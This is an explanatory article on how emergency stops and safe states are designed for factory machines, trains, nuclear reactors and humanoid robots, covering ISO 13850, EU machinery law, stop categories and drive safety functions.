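# Emergency stops: how machines, robots, vehicles and rockets are made stoppable, and what this offers for stopping AI

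## What an emergency stop is and what it must do

An emergency stop is a function that lets one person end or avert a dangerous situation at a machine with a single action. Most people know it as the red button on factory equipment or an escalator. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the requirements for industrial machinery in *Safety of machinery* (2015), which engineers know as ISO 13850. Designers of driverless vehicles, rockets and drones have had to solve the same problem where halting can itself be dangerous, and developers of AI systems now face a version of it. Factory machines are the simplest case, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

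### Four ways of halting one machine

In one example, a conveyor carries boxes to a robot arm, which stacks them on pallets. A fence with a gate for people surrounds the arm. Workers collect the full pallets at an opening fitted with a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who steps through.

A normal stop is the kind an operator uses to halt a production line at the end of a shift. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, requires every machine to have a control for it. This control must have priority over the start controls, and once the machine has stopped, the energy supply to its actuators (the motors and cylinders that move it) must be cut off. When the work requires a pause with the energy supply left on, the regulation allows an "operational stop" if the controls monitor and maintain the standstill.

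A protective stop happens without anyone deciding to stop the machine. If someone opens the gate while the arm is moving, a switch on the gate sends a stop command. The switch is an interlock, so it also prevents the arm from starting until the gate is shut. The light curtain does the same job at the pallet opening. If a person could reach the arm before it stops, a lock must hold the gate closed until the danger is over. The European Union requires this behaviour from guards and protective devices but does not define the term "protective stop".

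Now suppose that the conveyor catches a packer's sleeve outside the fence. The gate is shut, nobody has broken a beam, and the controls register nothing unusual. A colleague sees this and hits the emergency stop button, which exists for cases like this one, where a person notices something that no safeguard detects. According to ISO, its purpose is to avert actual or impending emergencies that arise from people's behaviour or from an unexpected hazardous event.

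A fitter who climbs inside to replace the belt should not rely on any of these. ISO notes that the emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. Anybody can release the button and press start, and the fitter inside cannot prevent it. The fitter therefore locks the machine out by disconnecting it from its energy at the isolator, padlocking the isolator and keeping the key. The European Union requires isolators for all energy sources. They must be lockable if reconnection could endanger someone, or if an operator cannot check from every point of access that the energy is still off. For a machine with a plug, pulling the plug is enough if the operator can check from all those points that it stays out. Energy left in the circuits must be able to drain away without risk.

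### Hazard, risk and the order of protective measures

The European Union defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of an injury. The swinging arm is still a hazard at night, but the risk is close to zero because the hall is empty. A safety function is something the machine does to keep risk down, and ISO defines it as a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. The gate interlock meets that definition, but the box counter does not. The emergency stop is also a safety function, although its failure makes no visible difference until somebody presses the button.

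The regulation requires manufacturers to carry out a risk assessment. They define the machine's limits, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identify the hazards, estimate the risk from each and decide whether to reduce it. To reduce a risk, they must first eliminate the hazard by design, or at least minimise the risk. They then add protective measures, such as guards, for the risks that remain. Finally, they tell users about any residual risk and any training or protective equipment they need. On the packing line, the manufacturer might choose a lighter arm and close the gap between belt and roller, then put up the fence with its gate, and then print the warning sign.

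The order makes sense because each measure depends more on people than the one before it. If a machine is designed without a gap, no sleeve can get caught there, whatever anyone does. A fence works as long as nobody takes it down, and a warning works only if someone reads it and remembers it at the right moment.

The emergency stop is outside this order. ISO classes it as a complementary protective measure and forbids its use as a substitute for safeguards, and the European Union also treats it as a backup. This is largely because people take time to react. If the arm moves at two metres per second and a bystander needs one second to notice the danger and reach the button, the arm has travelled two metres before the stop command goes out. A locked gate would have kept the victim out of reach. The person in trouble may also be alone, with no hand free to press the button. The button can limit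 an injury that is already under way and deal with situations the designer never thought of, but a designer who counts on it to do more will be tempted to leave out the gate.

How far the middle step must consist of physical barriers is disputed in the revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on risk assessment, from which ISO 13850 takes several of its definitions. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France said in April that the draft revision would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocking guards are not practical, which appeared incompatible with the regulation's demand for physical barriers. Some participants answered that physical guards should not be the only compliant solution. Participants agreed that the draft needed improvement and alignment, which leaves the question open. The regulation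 itself accepts protective devices as well as guards for moving parts that do the actual work, but only guards for parts that transmit motion.

### What ISO 13850 requires, and why

ISO sets out its requirements with little explanation, but most of the reasons are not hard to supply.

A single human action must be enough to start the emergency stop, because frightened people do badly with sequences and menus. For an ordinary control that performs several different actions, the European Union requires the machine to display the chosen action and, where necessary, have the operator confirm it. An emergency stop must work without confirmation, because a delay can result in someone losing a hand, while an unnecessary stop usually only loses some production.

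The emergency stop function must be available and working at all times, and it must override all other functions in every operating mode. This matters most during setting and cleaning, when a worker may have to run the machine with a guard open and stand close to the moving parts. Under the regulation, the selected operating mode overrides all other modes except the emergency stop. Similarly, when a line has several control positions, using one must lock out the others except for their stop controls and emergency stops, so a worker at any position can halt a line that somebody else is running.

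An emergency stop overrides everything else, but it does not necessarily cut everything off. ISO says that it must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression and the release of trapped persons. If the button also cut power to a mechanism that frees people, it could trap the person who needs help. Some auxiliary equipment may also have to keep running, and ISO gives the example of magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place. An electromagnetic chuck that lost power could release the workpiece while it was still spinning. The machine has to come to rest without creating additional hazards or needing further intervention, so the designer chooses how hard it brakes, whether it must shut down in a set sequence, and which stop category applies (stops are classified by when, if ever, power is removed from the actuators).

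Once someone has pressed the button, the stop must hold until someone resets it by hand, and until then no start command may affect anything it has stopped. The person who pressed it has probably run to help and can't watch the control panel, and another operator or the line's automatic program might try to carry on. The European Union also requires that it be impossible to engage the device without triggering a stop command. Otherwise a worker could see a pushed-in button and think a live machine had been stopped.

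Resetting an emergency stop is also a deliberate act, done at the device itself, for example by unlatching the button. The reset must not start the machine, only permit a restart, which takes a separate command. Someone who releases a button at one end of a long conveyor may see little of the other end, and the separate command gives people a second chance to look. ISO also wants the instructions to call for an inspection of the machine before anyone resets it. For the start itself, the European Union requires either that the operator can make sure from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the controls prevent a start while someone is there. Where neither is feasible, the machine must give a warning signal early enough for people to get out or prevent the start.

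The remaining requirement is that the decision to press the button, in ISO's words, "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The person at the button has perhaps a second to act and sees only part of the line. If a press might drop a load on somebody, that person would first have to work out whether pressing was wise, while the sleeve went on winding in. So the designer has to ensure beforehand that a stop is acceptable at every moment of the machine's cycle, with every load the arm may carry. The gripper must keep hold of its box, and the conveyor must not go on pushing boxes into a stationary arm. For machines that work together, the regulation requires the stop controls to halt related equipment as well, wherever its continued running could be dangerous.

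This rule assumes that the machine can be stopped acceptably from every state it can be in. An engineer can reasonably be asked to ensure this for a packing line, but plainly not for an aircraft in flight. The designer also cannot remove every consequence of pressing the button. Even with a better braking system, a worker who expects blame for an hour of lost production will still weigh the effects of pressing it.

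### Machines that need no emergency stop

ISO does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk. Under European Union rules, this can be because the device would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not enable the special measures needed to deal with the risk. For example, a second button adds nothing to a small machine whose ordinary stop control already halts it as fast as possible. Even a very dangerous machine may be exempt if an emergency stop would not help.

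The other exemption covers hand-held and hand-operated machines in ISO's wording, and portable hand-held or hand-guided machines in the European Union's. Neither text gives a reason, but presumably it is that someone using an electric drill already has a finger on the switch and can let go faster than they could find a separate button. These machines must still have a normal stop.

### Which documents bind whom

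An ISO standard is binding only when a law or a contract refers to it. ISO sorts its machinery standards into three types. Type A covers basic concepts, type B covers aspects or safeguards common to many machines, and type C covers particular machines. ISO 13850 is a type-B standard. Where a type-C standard differs from it, the type-C standard takes precedence, so the builder of a robot cell must also check the robot standards.

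The Machinery Regulation is directly applicable law in all European Union member states, and manufacturers must meet its design requirements. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces Directive 2006/42/EC. Machines placed on the market before that date in conformity with the directive may remain on sale. Member states set the penalties, which may be criminal for serious infringements.

Harmonised standards link European Union law to technical standards. Once the European Union has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows that standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European edition of ISO 13850 is *EN ISO 13850:2015* (2015), issued by CEN, the European standards committee. The lists of harmonised standards for the new regulation were late,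 however. At the April 2026 meeting, the European Commission had not yet published its first decision on harmonised standards under the regulation, and the review of some 670 existing standards was not quite complete. The legal requirements apply whether or not the lists are ready.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has already amended the Machinery Regulation on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not change the Machinery Regulation's starting date, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, the French occupational-risk body. The technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now apply to manufacturers through the Machinery Regulation instead of the EU's general AI Act, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. The regulation already requires manufacturers to prevent changes to a machine's settings or rules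 that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine generates while learning. It also requires that nothing prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command.

In the United States, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration regulates employers rather than machine builders. Its lockout rule requires employers to have workers isolate a machine from its energy sources before servicing it, and a push button does not count as an isolating device under the rule.

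The current edition of ISO 13850 is the third, published in 2015 to replace the 2006 edition. ISO confirmed it in December 2020 and opened another periodic review on 15 October 2025. In August 2026 the British standards catalogue still listed it as "Current, Under Review", so the 2015 requirements still applied. A thorough rewrite would probably have to wait for the revision of ISO 12100. In December 2025 the engineer Paul Yu reported in Cristal Standards' *Bringing Safety Thinking into the Digital Age* that the draft of ISO 12100 was in its second round of enquiry, and that most committees preferred to see it finished before they aligned their own standards with it.

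## Deciding which state is safe when a machine fails

A designer must decide what condition the machine should stop in before promising that a stop will be acceptable at every moment. Engineers call this the safe state, the condition a system must reach and hold so that it is no longer dangerous. On the packing line, it is a belt at rest with the motor off. For other machines the safe state is less obvious, and designers find it by going through the hazards one by one and asking what would happen if the machine lost power, signal or control right now.

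Some machines are safe once the power is off because nothing is left to control. Such a machine is fail-passive, and the designer can build every stop around cutting the power. Other machines, such as a rolling train, stay dangerous until something acts on them. The designer can store the means of acting inside the machine and have a loss of power or signal trigger it. Engineers call any design fail-safe if a fault, including a loss of this kind, leads to the safe state. A fail-passive machine meets this definition with almost no extra design work. The hardest cases are machines that become dangerous when they stop working. An airliner's flight controls, for example, have to be fail-operational, which means that they can keep performing a necessary function after a fault.

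Which state is safe depends on the hazard and the moment, so the same part may need to fail in different states. For example, a valve on a reactor's cooling line may have to close to contain a leak but stay open to carry heat away, and a spring that moves the valve to a set position on failure can do only one of these.

### The automatic air brake

The earliest railway air brakes were not fail-safe. The driver sent compressed air down a pipe to a brake cylinder on each car, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. The automatic air brake, which George Westinghouse developed around 1870, reverses the logic:

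1. A compressor on the locomotive fills a pipe that runs the length of the train. Through a valve on each car, the pipe also fills an air reservoir there.
2. While the pipe is at full pressure, the valve leaves the brake cylinder open to the atmosphere and the brakes stay off.
3. To brake, the driver lets air out of the pipe. The pressure in each reservoir is now higher than in the pipe, and the difference moves the valve. Air flows from the reservoir into the cylinder and presses the brake blocks against the wheels.
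4. To release the brakes, the driver refills the pipe. The valve moves back, empties the cylinder and recharges the reservoir.

If a coupling breaks, the hoses tear apart and both halves of the train lose pipe pressure. Step 3 then happens on every car without anyone doing anything. In 1893 the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit brakes that act along the whole train, as *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts.

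The design protects against a loss of pressure, but not against pressure that stays in the pipe when it should drop. Each car has cocks at its ends so that railway workers can uncouple it without setting the brakes. If someone forgets to reopen a cock, the cars behind it keep their pipe pressure when the driver brakes, so their brakes stay off. In one count of eleven accidents in New Zealand, eight happened because somebody had left a cock closed. The brake signal can also take up to two minutes to reach the back of a long freight train. The reservoirs eventually leak, so a parked train needs handbrakes. Designers who call a system "fail-safe" therefore need to specify which faults it covers.

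### When cutting the power does harm

A crane or an electromagnetic chuck could drop what it is holding if its power failed, but the designer can often change the hardware so that losing power is harmless. On a typical hoist, springs clamp the brake shut and electricity holds it open, so the load stays where it is if the power fails. A chuck with permanent magnets may need electricity only to switch its grip on or off. Even for an ordinary escalator, the safe state is not quite as simple as it looks, because a sudden stop can injure the people standing on it, as Perez notes.

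Perez puts process plants in a separate class, sequenced shutdown. Suppose two liquids react in a vessel and give off heat. A pump feeds in one of them, a stirrer mixes them, and cold water runs through a jacket around the vessel. If a power cut stops the pump, stirrer and cooling water at once, the liquids already inside keep reacting without cooling. The heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat, and the vessel may burst. A safe shutdown closes the feed first, keeps the stirrer and cooling water running until the reaction has died down, and then switches them off.

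Designers can make part of this sequence happen without power. When the power fails, one spring closes the feed valve and another opens the cooling valve. A spring can't turn a stirrer for an hour, so the stirrer needs a backup power supply. Alternatively, the designer can mount a tank of cold liquid above the vessel and let the liquid drain in by gravity.

Stopping is the right response to most faults on a railway, including a train coming apart, but stopping a burning train in a tunnel would leave the passengers in smoke, a long walk from the exit. It is usually better to drive on to the next station or into the open air, so on many trains the driver can override the passengers' emergency brake handle. The override does not help if the fire burns through a brake hose, because the brakes apply whenever the pipe loses pressure, whatever the cause, and the train stops in the tunnel.

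### Decay heat at Fukushima Daiichi

A nuclear reactor can shut down as designed and still be destroyed by the heat it goes on producing. Shutdown ends the chain reaction, but the fission products keep decaying and releasing heat, which operators cannot stop. If the reactor has been running steadily for a long time, this decay heat is about 6.5% of its previous power at the moment of shutdown, about 1.5% after an hour, 0.4% after a day and 0.2% after a week. A reactor that had been producing 2,000 megawatts of heat would therefore produce 130 megawatts at shutdown and 8 megawatts a day later.

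At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, three of the six reactors were running when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sensors detected the ground motion and triggered an automatic shutdown, which brought the fission under control. Most of the cooling systems needed electricity to run or to be controlled. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. About fifty minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami with a run-up height of 14 to 15 metres overwhelmed seawalls designed for 5.5 metres. It flooded the generators or their connections, and five of the six units lost all alternating current. Without lasting cooling, the fuel in the three reactors that had been running overheated and melted.

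The emergency stop in the narrow sense had worked, but the part of the safe state that needed power failed, and it needed power for a long time. Even spent fuel has to stay under water for at least a year, and typically for ten to twenty years.

### A robot that falls when switched off

A walking humanoid robot poses the same difficulty in a factory. Its computer must constantly correct its balance to keep it upright, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (August 2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens reported how far existing safety methods apply to such a robot. They call the obstacle the "fail-passive gap". The established standards for machine controls assume that a machine is safe without power, which isn't true of a biped.

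The robot, a Unitree G1, picks up and drops one-inch cubes beside a conveyor in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor encloses most of the space and a light curtain guards the open side. If someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sends a stop command over a wireless link. A program on the robot's computer receives it and instructs the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced stand. The robot also stops if the link fails, and it stays stopped until someone resets the system by hand.

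Everything up to the outgoing command consists of certified components, and established methods can assess its reliability. A comparable Siemens chain for ordinary machines reaches performance level e, the highest grade for a safety function. That chain ends in two contactors, switches that cut the power to the motors. The humanoid instead has a standard computer with no safety rating and a proprietary balancing program whose rate of dangerous failures nobody has established. Ding and colleagues therefore claim no certification for the complete system. They also have not yet calculated a failure rate for their own sensors and controller, so for now their assessment of even the certifiable part relies on the comparison with the Siemens chain.

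They did draw up a timing budget:

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
| Controller completes its program cycle | 15–40 |
| Command crosses the wireless link | 30–39 (limit: 192) |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a balanced stand | 300–1,000 |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. That is consistent with a wireless delay of 39 milliseconds, but the system tolerates up to 192 milliseconds before a watchdog timer treats the link as lost. With the longer delay, the total is about 1.27 seconds. The standard for positioning light curtains assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person covers about 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2 metres in 1.27 seconds. Both distances exceed the shorter side of the workspace, and the robot may be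 walking towards the person during that time.

Most of the delay in stopping a humanoid robot comes from its legs, and how long it lasts depends on where the robot is in its stride. With both feet on the ground it can slow down quickly, but on one leg it generally has to finish the step first. Braking harder may make matters worse, because an abrupt halt can tip the robot over. Unlike a belt, which stays at rest without electricity or software, a humanoid that has stopped can still fall over because of a sensor fault.

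To test how the robot responds to a loss of communication, the engineers interrupted the link in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. This shows that the mechanism works, but twelve trials are far too few to reveal a fault that topples the robot once in a thousand stops. Ding and colleagues left measuring stopping distances and false alarms to a later study.

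They write that the stop "tentatively" resembles Stop Category 1, a controlled stop followed by the removal of power, but that a firm classification depends on whether and when the robot's power goes off. It is clearly not Category 0, which removes power immediately. Until the power is off, anyone who enters the cell is next to a powered machine that has to keep its balance.

### Predicting whether a robot can still stop

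A biped can't stop safely from every posture, so some researchers have trained software to estimate whether it can at a given moment. For *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), Sun, Pan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens recorded a G1 as it carried objects from a conveyor cart. They loaded the recorded states into a simulator, triggered the stop routine from each one, and noted whether the robot reached a stable standing pose without falling or hitting anything. They trained a neural network to predict the outcome, then collected extra examples where its predictions were worst. If the predicted chance of a safe stop drops too low, the monitor can start the stop itself, before the robot gets into a position from which it can't stop safely.

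Failures in this task typically occurred when the robot's legs were still and its arms hit something while moving to the standing pose. Fewer than half were falls. The stop routine took no account of the robot's surroundings, so whether a stop was safe depended partly on what objects were nearby.

In five new runs on the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones, so it would interrupt the robot in nearly a third of safe states. With a stricter threshold, it caught more than 99% of unsafe states in simulation. Sun and colleagues argue that this satisfies Safety Integrity Level 2, the second of four grades for the reliability of safety functions. The figure doesn't show this, because it measures predictions on simulated states, while the grade concerns how often the whole safety function fails, including its sensors, computer and software. Predictions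 can also get worse when conditions change. In another of their simulations, accuracy on unsafe states dropped from 88.8% to 74.7% when the floor had more grip. Ding and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the monitor, wrote five months later that such a method does not by itself provide the evidence that certification requires.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a second option, which is for the robot to fall on purpose when stopping would fail. The learned stop routine brought a simulated G1 humanoid to a stand in 96.4% of 179,650 trials, with starting postures and speeds taken from recordings of human movement. It became unreliable at around 2 to 3 metres per second. While the robot runs, one estimator predicts the probability that the stop will succeed, and another measures danger from the robot's height, tilt and speed. The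 robot attempts the stop only if both readings are favourable five times in a row, which takes a tenth of a second. Otherwise its motors switch to damping, so the joints resist the fall but don't keep the robot upright.

In a test of 16,161 stops from the kind of movement used in training, 797 would have failed, and the rule approved only 31 of these. It also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded, so a robot following the rule would fall 2,288 times, nearly always with its joints damped, compared with 797 times if it always tried to stop. The rule is an improvement only if a damped fall does much less harm than a failed stop. Long and colleagues call their fall routine basic and leave a better one to others. On unfamiliar human movements, a classifier that required both estimators to agree still approved 18.5% of the stops that went on to fail.

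The evidence from the real robot is weaker. During the hardest of five movements, 28 of 30 attempted stops failed, as the estimators had predicted. For the second hardest, the paper gives one failure in 30 in one place and a 50% failure rate in another. The team had not recorded the robot's pose, so it inferred the failures from the output of the same estimators it was testing.

Long and colleagues also describe a case their system does not handle. A robot may be unable to stop now but able to stop a moment later if it keeps going, as presumably happens in the middle of a jump. The best response to the emergency stop would then be to wait, which is hard to reconcile with a function that must override everything else.

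### The standard for balancing robots

No finished standard specifies which of these solutions is acceptable. BSI, the British standards body, has published a proposal for one that explains the gap in existing standards. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply to industry.

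The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO says it applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it doesn't apply to humanoids in homes. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into their operations.

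By June 2026 ISO had begun consulting its committee on a draft. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that started in January 2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the ISO working group, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, which would mean publication in mid-2028. A humanoids study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) identified stability as the "critical bottleneck", the area that most urgently needs performance measures and safety tests. The Siemens results support that judgement, since the only part of the chain that nobody could certify was the part that keeps the robot standing.

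### The price of fail-operational design

When a function must continue after a fault, engineers usually install more than one component that can perform it. Suppose a pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed. Two pumps that fail independently will fail together once in 10,000 times. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, they will fail together about once in 1,000 times, and adding a third identical pump will hardly help.

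Fukushima Daiichi had thirteen emergency diesel generators, but only one kept supplying power after the flood. Three were air-cooled, so they did not depend on the wrecked seawater pumps, but two of those became useless because their switchgear was in a flooded basement. Spare generators protect against one that won't start, but the flood reached nearly all of them at once.

Backups also run out. The IAEA reports that the plant's batteries could support the units for eight hours without alternating current. The backup condensers in Unit 1 held enough water for eight hours, and the steam-driven cooling pumps in Units 2 and 3 were designed to run for at least four. Designers base these periods mainly on how long they expect restoring power to take. But the flood knocked out battery power in Units 1, 2 and 4 within 10 to 15 minutes.

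A system running on its backup should therefore use the time to reach a less demanding state. An airliner that has lost an engine diverts to a nearby airport, and a driverless car with a failed computer has to get out of traffic before its backup computer fails too. A humanoid could kneel or sit down and then switch off its motors, but it will still fall if a second fault comes before it has finished.

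Redundancy also creates faults that a simpler machine cannot have. When two balance sensors disagree, the controller needs a third reading or some other way to decide which is wrong. The device that switches from the main supply to the backup can fail or switch at the wrong moment. So it is usually better, if the job allows it, to change the machine so that it is safe without power. For many factory tasks, a robot with arms on a wide wheeled base would do as well as one with legs, and it would not fall over when somebody cut the power.

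The table applies the question to the cases in this section.

| Situation | Effect of losing power, signal or control now | Suitable design | What the design depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing conveyor | The belt coasts to rest | Fail-passive: cut the power | Nothing once the belt is still |
| Moving train | The train rolls on | Fail-safe: lost pipe pressure applies the brakes | Charged reservoirs and open cocks |
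| Train on fire in a tunnel | The train stops in the smoke | Fail-operational: drive on to a station or the open air | Traction power and an intact brake pipe |
| Hoist with a load | The load drops | Fail-safe: springs clamp the brake | Sound springs and brake linings |
| Electromagnetic chuck with a spinning workpiece | The workpiece flies off | Fail-operational: power the magnet until the spindle stops | A backup supply, unless permanent magnets do the holding |
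| Vessel with a heat-producing reaction | The contents overheat | Sequenced shutdown: fail-safe valves, fail-operational stirring | The right order and a backup supply |
| Nuclear reactor after shutdown | The fuel overheats | Fail-operational cooling | Water, and usually power, long after the shutdown |
| Walking humanoid | The robot falls | Fail-operational balancing until it reaches a stable posture, with a damped fall as the last resort | Battery, sensors, computer and balancing software |
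| Humanoid sitting on the floor | The robot stays there | Fail-passive: cut the power | A posture that is stable without the motors |

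## Choosing how the machine comes to rest

Once designers know which state is safe, they have to choose how the machine gets there. A conveyor can coast to a stop, which is slow but needs only friction. Braking with the motor is faster, but it relies on electronics that can fail during the stop.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) divides stops into three categories in IEC 60204-1, its standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019), in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, a guide from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, set out the definitions:

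- **Category 0:** The stop command removes power from the actuators immediately. The machine coasts until friction or a mechanical brake stops it. The IEC calls this an uncontrolled stop, because no control system governs how the machine slows down.
- **Category 1:** The actuators brake the machine under power. Once it has stopped, the power goes off.
- **Category 2:** The actuators brake the machine under power, and the power stays available afterwards.

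A higher stop category number means only that the power stays on longer, not that the stop is safer or more urgent. The Machinery Regulation's operational stop, with its monitored standstill, corresponds to category 2.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. JVL's motor manual section *Emergency stop considerations* reproduces this rule from an older edition of IEC 60204-1. The sensor manufacturer Leuze's guide *E-Stop* gives the same two categories for the 2019 European edition.

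Category 2 is unsuitable for emergency stops because it leaves the motor powered and relies on the controls to keep the machine still. When someone presses the emergency stop, people may not yet know what has gone wrong, and the controls could be the cause. People may then spend several minutes with their hands in the machine, freeing a colleague. If the motor has no power, a wrong signal from the controller can't move it.

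Modern drives can monitor a powered standstill and cut the power if the motor moves. This weakens the argument but doesn't remove it, because the monitor can react only after movement has begun, and a hand caught between two rollers may have no room for even a few millimetres of movement. Someone who opens a guard to measure a workpiece is in a better position, because the machine is working normally and they can choose where to put their hands.

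### How a motor drive carries out the stop

Many machines control the speed of their motors with a frequency inverter, which converts mains electricity into alternating current of adjustable frequency. Electronic switches inside the inverter generate this current in rapid pulses, and the current produces the rotating magnetic field that turns the motor. Manufacturers now build safety functions into these drives, following the standard IEC 61800-5-2. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, by a maker of safety controls, matches three of the functions to the stop categories:

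| Stop category | Drive function | Sequence after the command | Permitted for an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe torque off (STO) | Power off, then coasting | Yes |
| 1 | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Braking, then STO | Yes |
| 2 | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | Braking, then safe operating stop (SOS) | No |

Safe torque off prevents the motor from receiving any power that could produce force. The inverter typically does this by blocking the pulses to its electronic switches. A contactor in the mains supply can do the same, but the inverter must then recharge its internal circuit before the machine can run again.

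The name STO is easy to misread. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes its purpose as preventing an unintended start, and it doesn't slow a moving motor down. It also doesn't make the wiring safe to touch. Werner and colleagues warn that high voltages may still be present at the motor terminals. Engineers use "emergency off" for a function that cuts off the electricity to protect people from shock. The IEC has distinguished "emergency off" from "emergency stop" since 2005, but in 2019 people were still labelling emergency stops "emergency off".

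Safe stop 1 exists in three versions. In SS1-t, the drive begins to brake and a timer triggers STO after a fixed delay. In SS1-r, a monitor checks that the speed is falling along a permitted ramp and triggers STO when the motor has almost stopped, or immediately if the speed leaves the ramp. In SS1-d, the safety function controls the deceleration itself. Werner and colleagues knew of no product that used SS1-d. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Safety subfunctions according to EN 61800-5-2* (2026) lists only the timed and ramp-monitored versions for a current drive.

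Safe stop 2 has the same three versions but ends in a safe operating stop. The motor stays powered to resist outside forces, and a monitor checks that it stays within a set distance of its stopping point. If the motor moves further, the drive triggers STO. Safe stop 2 lets an operator measure a half-finished workpiece on a lathe without the machine losing its position.

### Stopping distance with and without braking

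Suppose a load is moving at 2 m/s and the controls take 0.1 seconds to respond. It travels 0.2 metres before it starts to slow down. The rest of the distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

If the load coasts and friction slows it by 1 m/s², it travels another 2 metres, for a total of 2.2 metres, and takes 2.1 seconds to stop. If the drive brakes it at 5 m/s², it travels another 0.4 metres, for a total of 0.6 metres, and stops after half a second. Doubling the speed to 4 m/s more than triples both totals, to 8.4 metres if the load coasts and 2 metres if the drive brakes it.

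The Machinery Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2026) requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. For this load, that suggests braking. But if friction in the line alone slowed the load at 4 m/s², it would coast to a stop in 0.7 metres, only 10 centimetres more than with braking. Category 0 would then probably be the better choice, because it has fewer parts that can fail.

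A mechanical brake is a third option. If springs close the brake 0.1 seconds after the power goes off, and the brake then slows the load at 5 m/s², the load stops within about 0.76 metres. This is still a category 0 stop, and it works without the drive's electronics, but each stop wears the brake.

### When the drive fails to brake

In a category 1 stop, an ordinary control function with no safety rating often brakes the machine. Schneider Electric states that its drive's controlled stop is neither safety-relevant nor monitored, and that it does not perform as defined if the power fails or the drive detects an error. A separate safety-related device must therefore remove the power after a delay.

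The timer cuts the power whatever the drive does. Without it, a drive that failed to respond to the command to brake could keep the load moving indefinitely. But Werner and colleagues point out that braking can fail unnoticed while the timer is running, and in the worst case the motor could accelerate.

In the example, suppose the drive fails to brake and the motor keeps running at 2 m/s until the timer removes the power, 0.5 seconds after braking should have started. The load travels 0.2 metres during the response time, 1 metre while the timer runs and 2 metres while coasting. The total is 3.2 metres, 1 metre more than if the machine had cut the power immediately instead of trying to brake.

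The result is worse still if the motor accelerates the load. Friction supplies 1 m/s² of the normal braking, so the motor supplies the other 4 m/s². If the motor pushes just as hard in the wrong direction, the load accelerates at 3 m/s² and reaches 3.5 m/s before the timer cuts the power. It travels 7.7 metres in total before stopping.

A ramp monitor limits the damage because it can remove the power before the timer runs out. The table assumes that the monitor detects the fault and removes the power within 0.05 seconds.

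| Course of the stop | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0, coasting | 2.2 m | 2.1 s |
| Category 0 with a spring-applied brake | 0.76 m | 0.58 s |
| Category 1, braking works | 0.6 m | 0.5 s |
| Category 1, motor runs on until the timer cuts the power | 3.2 m | 2.6 s |
| Category 1, motor accelerates until the timer cuts the power | 7.7 m | 4.1 s |
| Category 1, motor runs on until the monitor cuts the power | 2.3 m | 2.15 s |
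| Category 1, motor accelerates until the monitor cuts the power | 2.6 m | 2.3 s |
| Category 1, motor runs on until the monitor cuts the power and a spring-applied brake closes | 0.86 m | 0.63 s |

If the delay is too short, the power is cut before the load has stopped, and the load coasts the rest of the way. The delay must therefore be long enough for the heaviest load, which makes it longer than a light load needs. But each extra tenth of a second adds 0.2 metres to the stopping distance if the motor keeps running. An ABB robot controller, described in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, brakes with its motors and removes the power after about a second. With that delay, the example load could travel 4.2 metres if its motor kept running.

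Werner and colleagues consider ramp monitoring essential for a sugar centrifuge. If the load becomes unbalanced, the drive has to stop a drum weighing tonnes before it breaks loose. A timer would not help if a defective drive sped the drum up, because the drum could break loose before the timer ran out. A timer may be enough for a slow conveyor behind a locked gate.

### Holding a load against gravity

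Removing the power from a vertical axis, such as on a robot that lifts engine blocks, doesn't leave the load at rest. Industrial Technology's *Intelligent monitoring of brakes for vertical axes* notes that some drives can stop a vertical load during a power failure but can't hold it in place without power. A spring-applied brake usually holds it instead. Under the Machinery Regulation, loads must not creep dangerously or fall freely and unexpectedly, even if the power fails.

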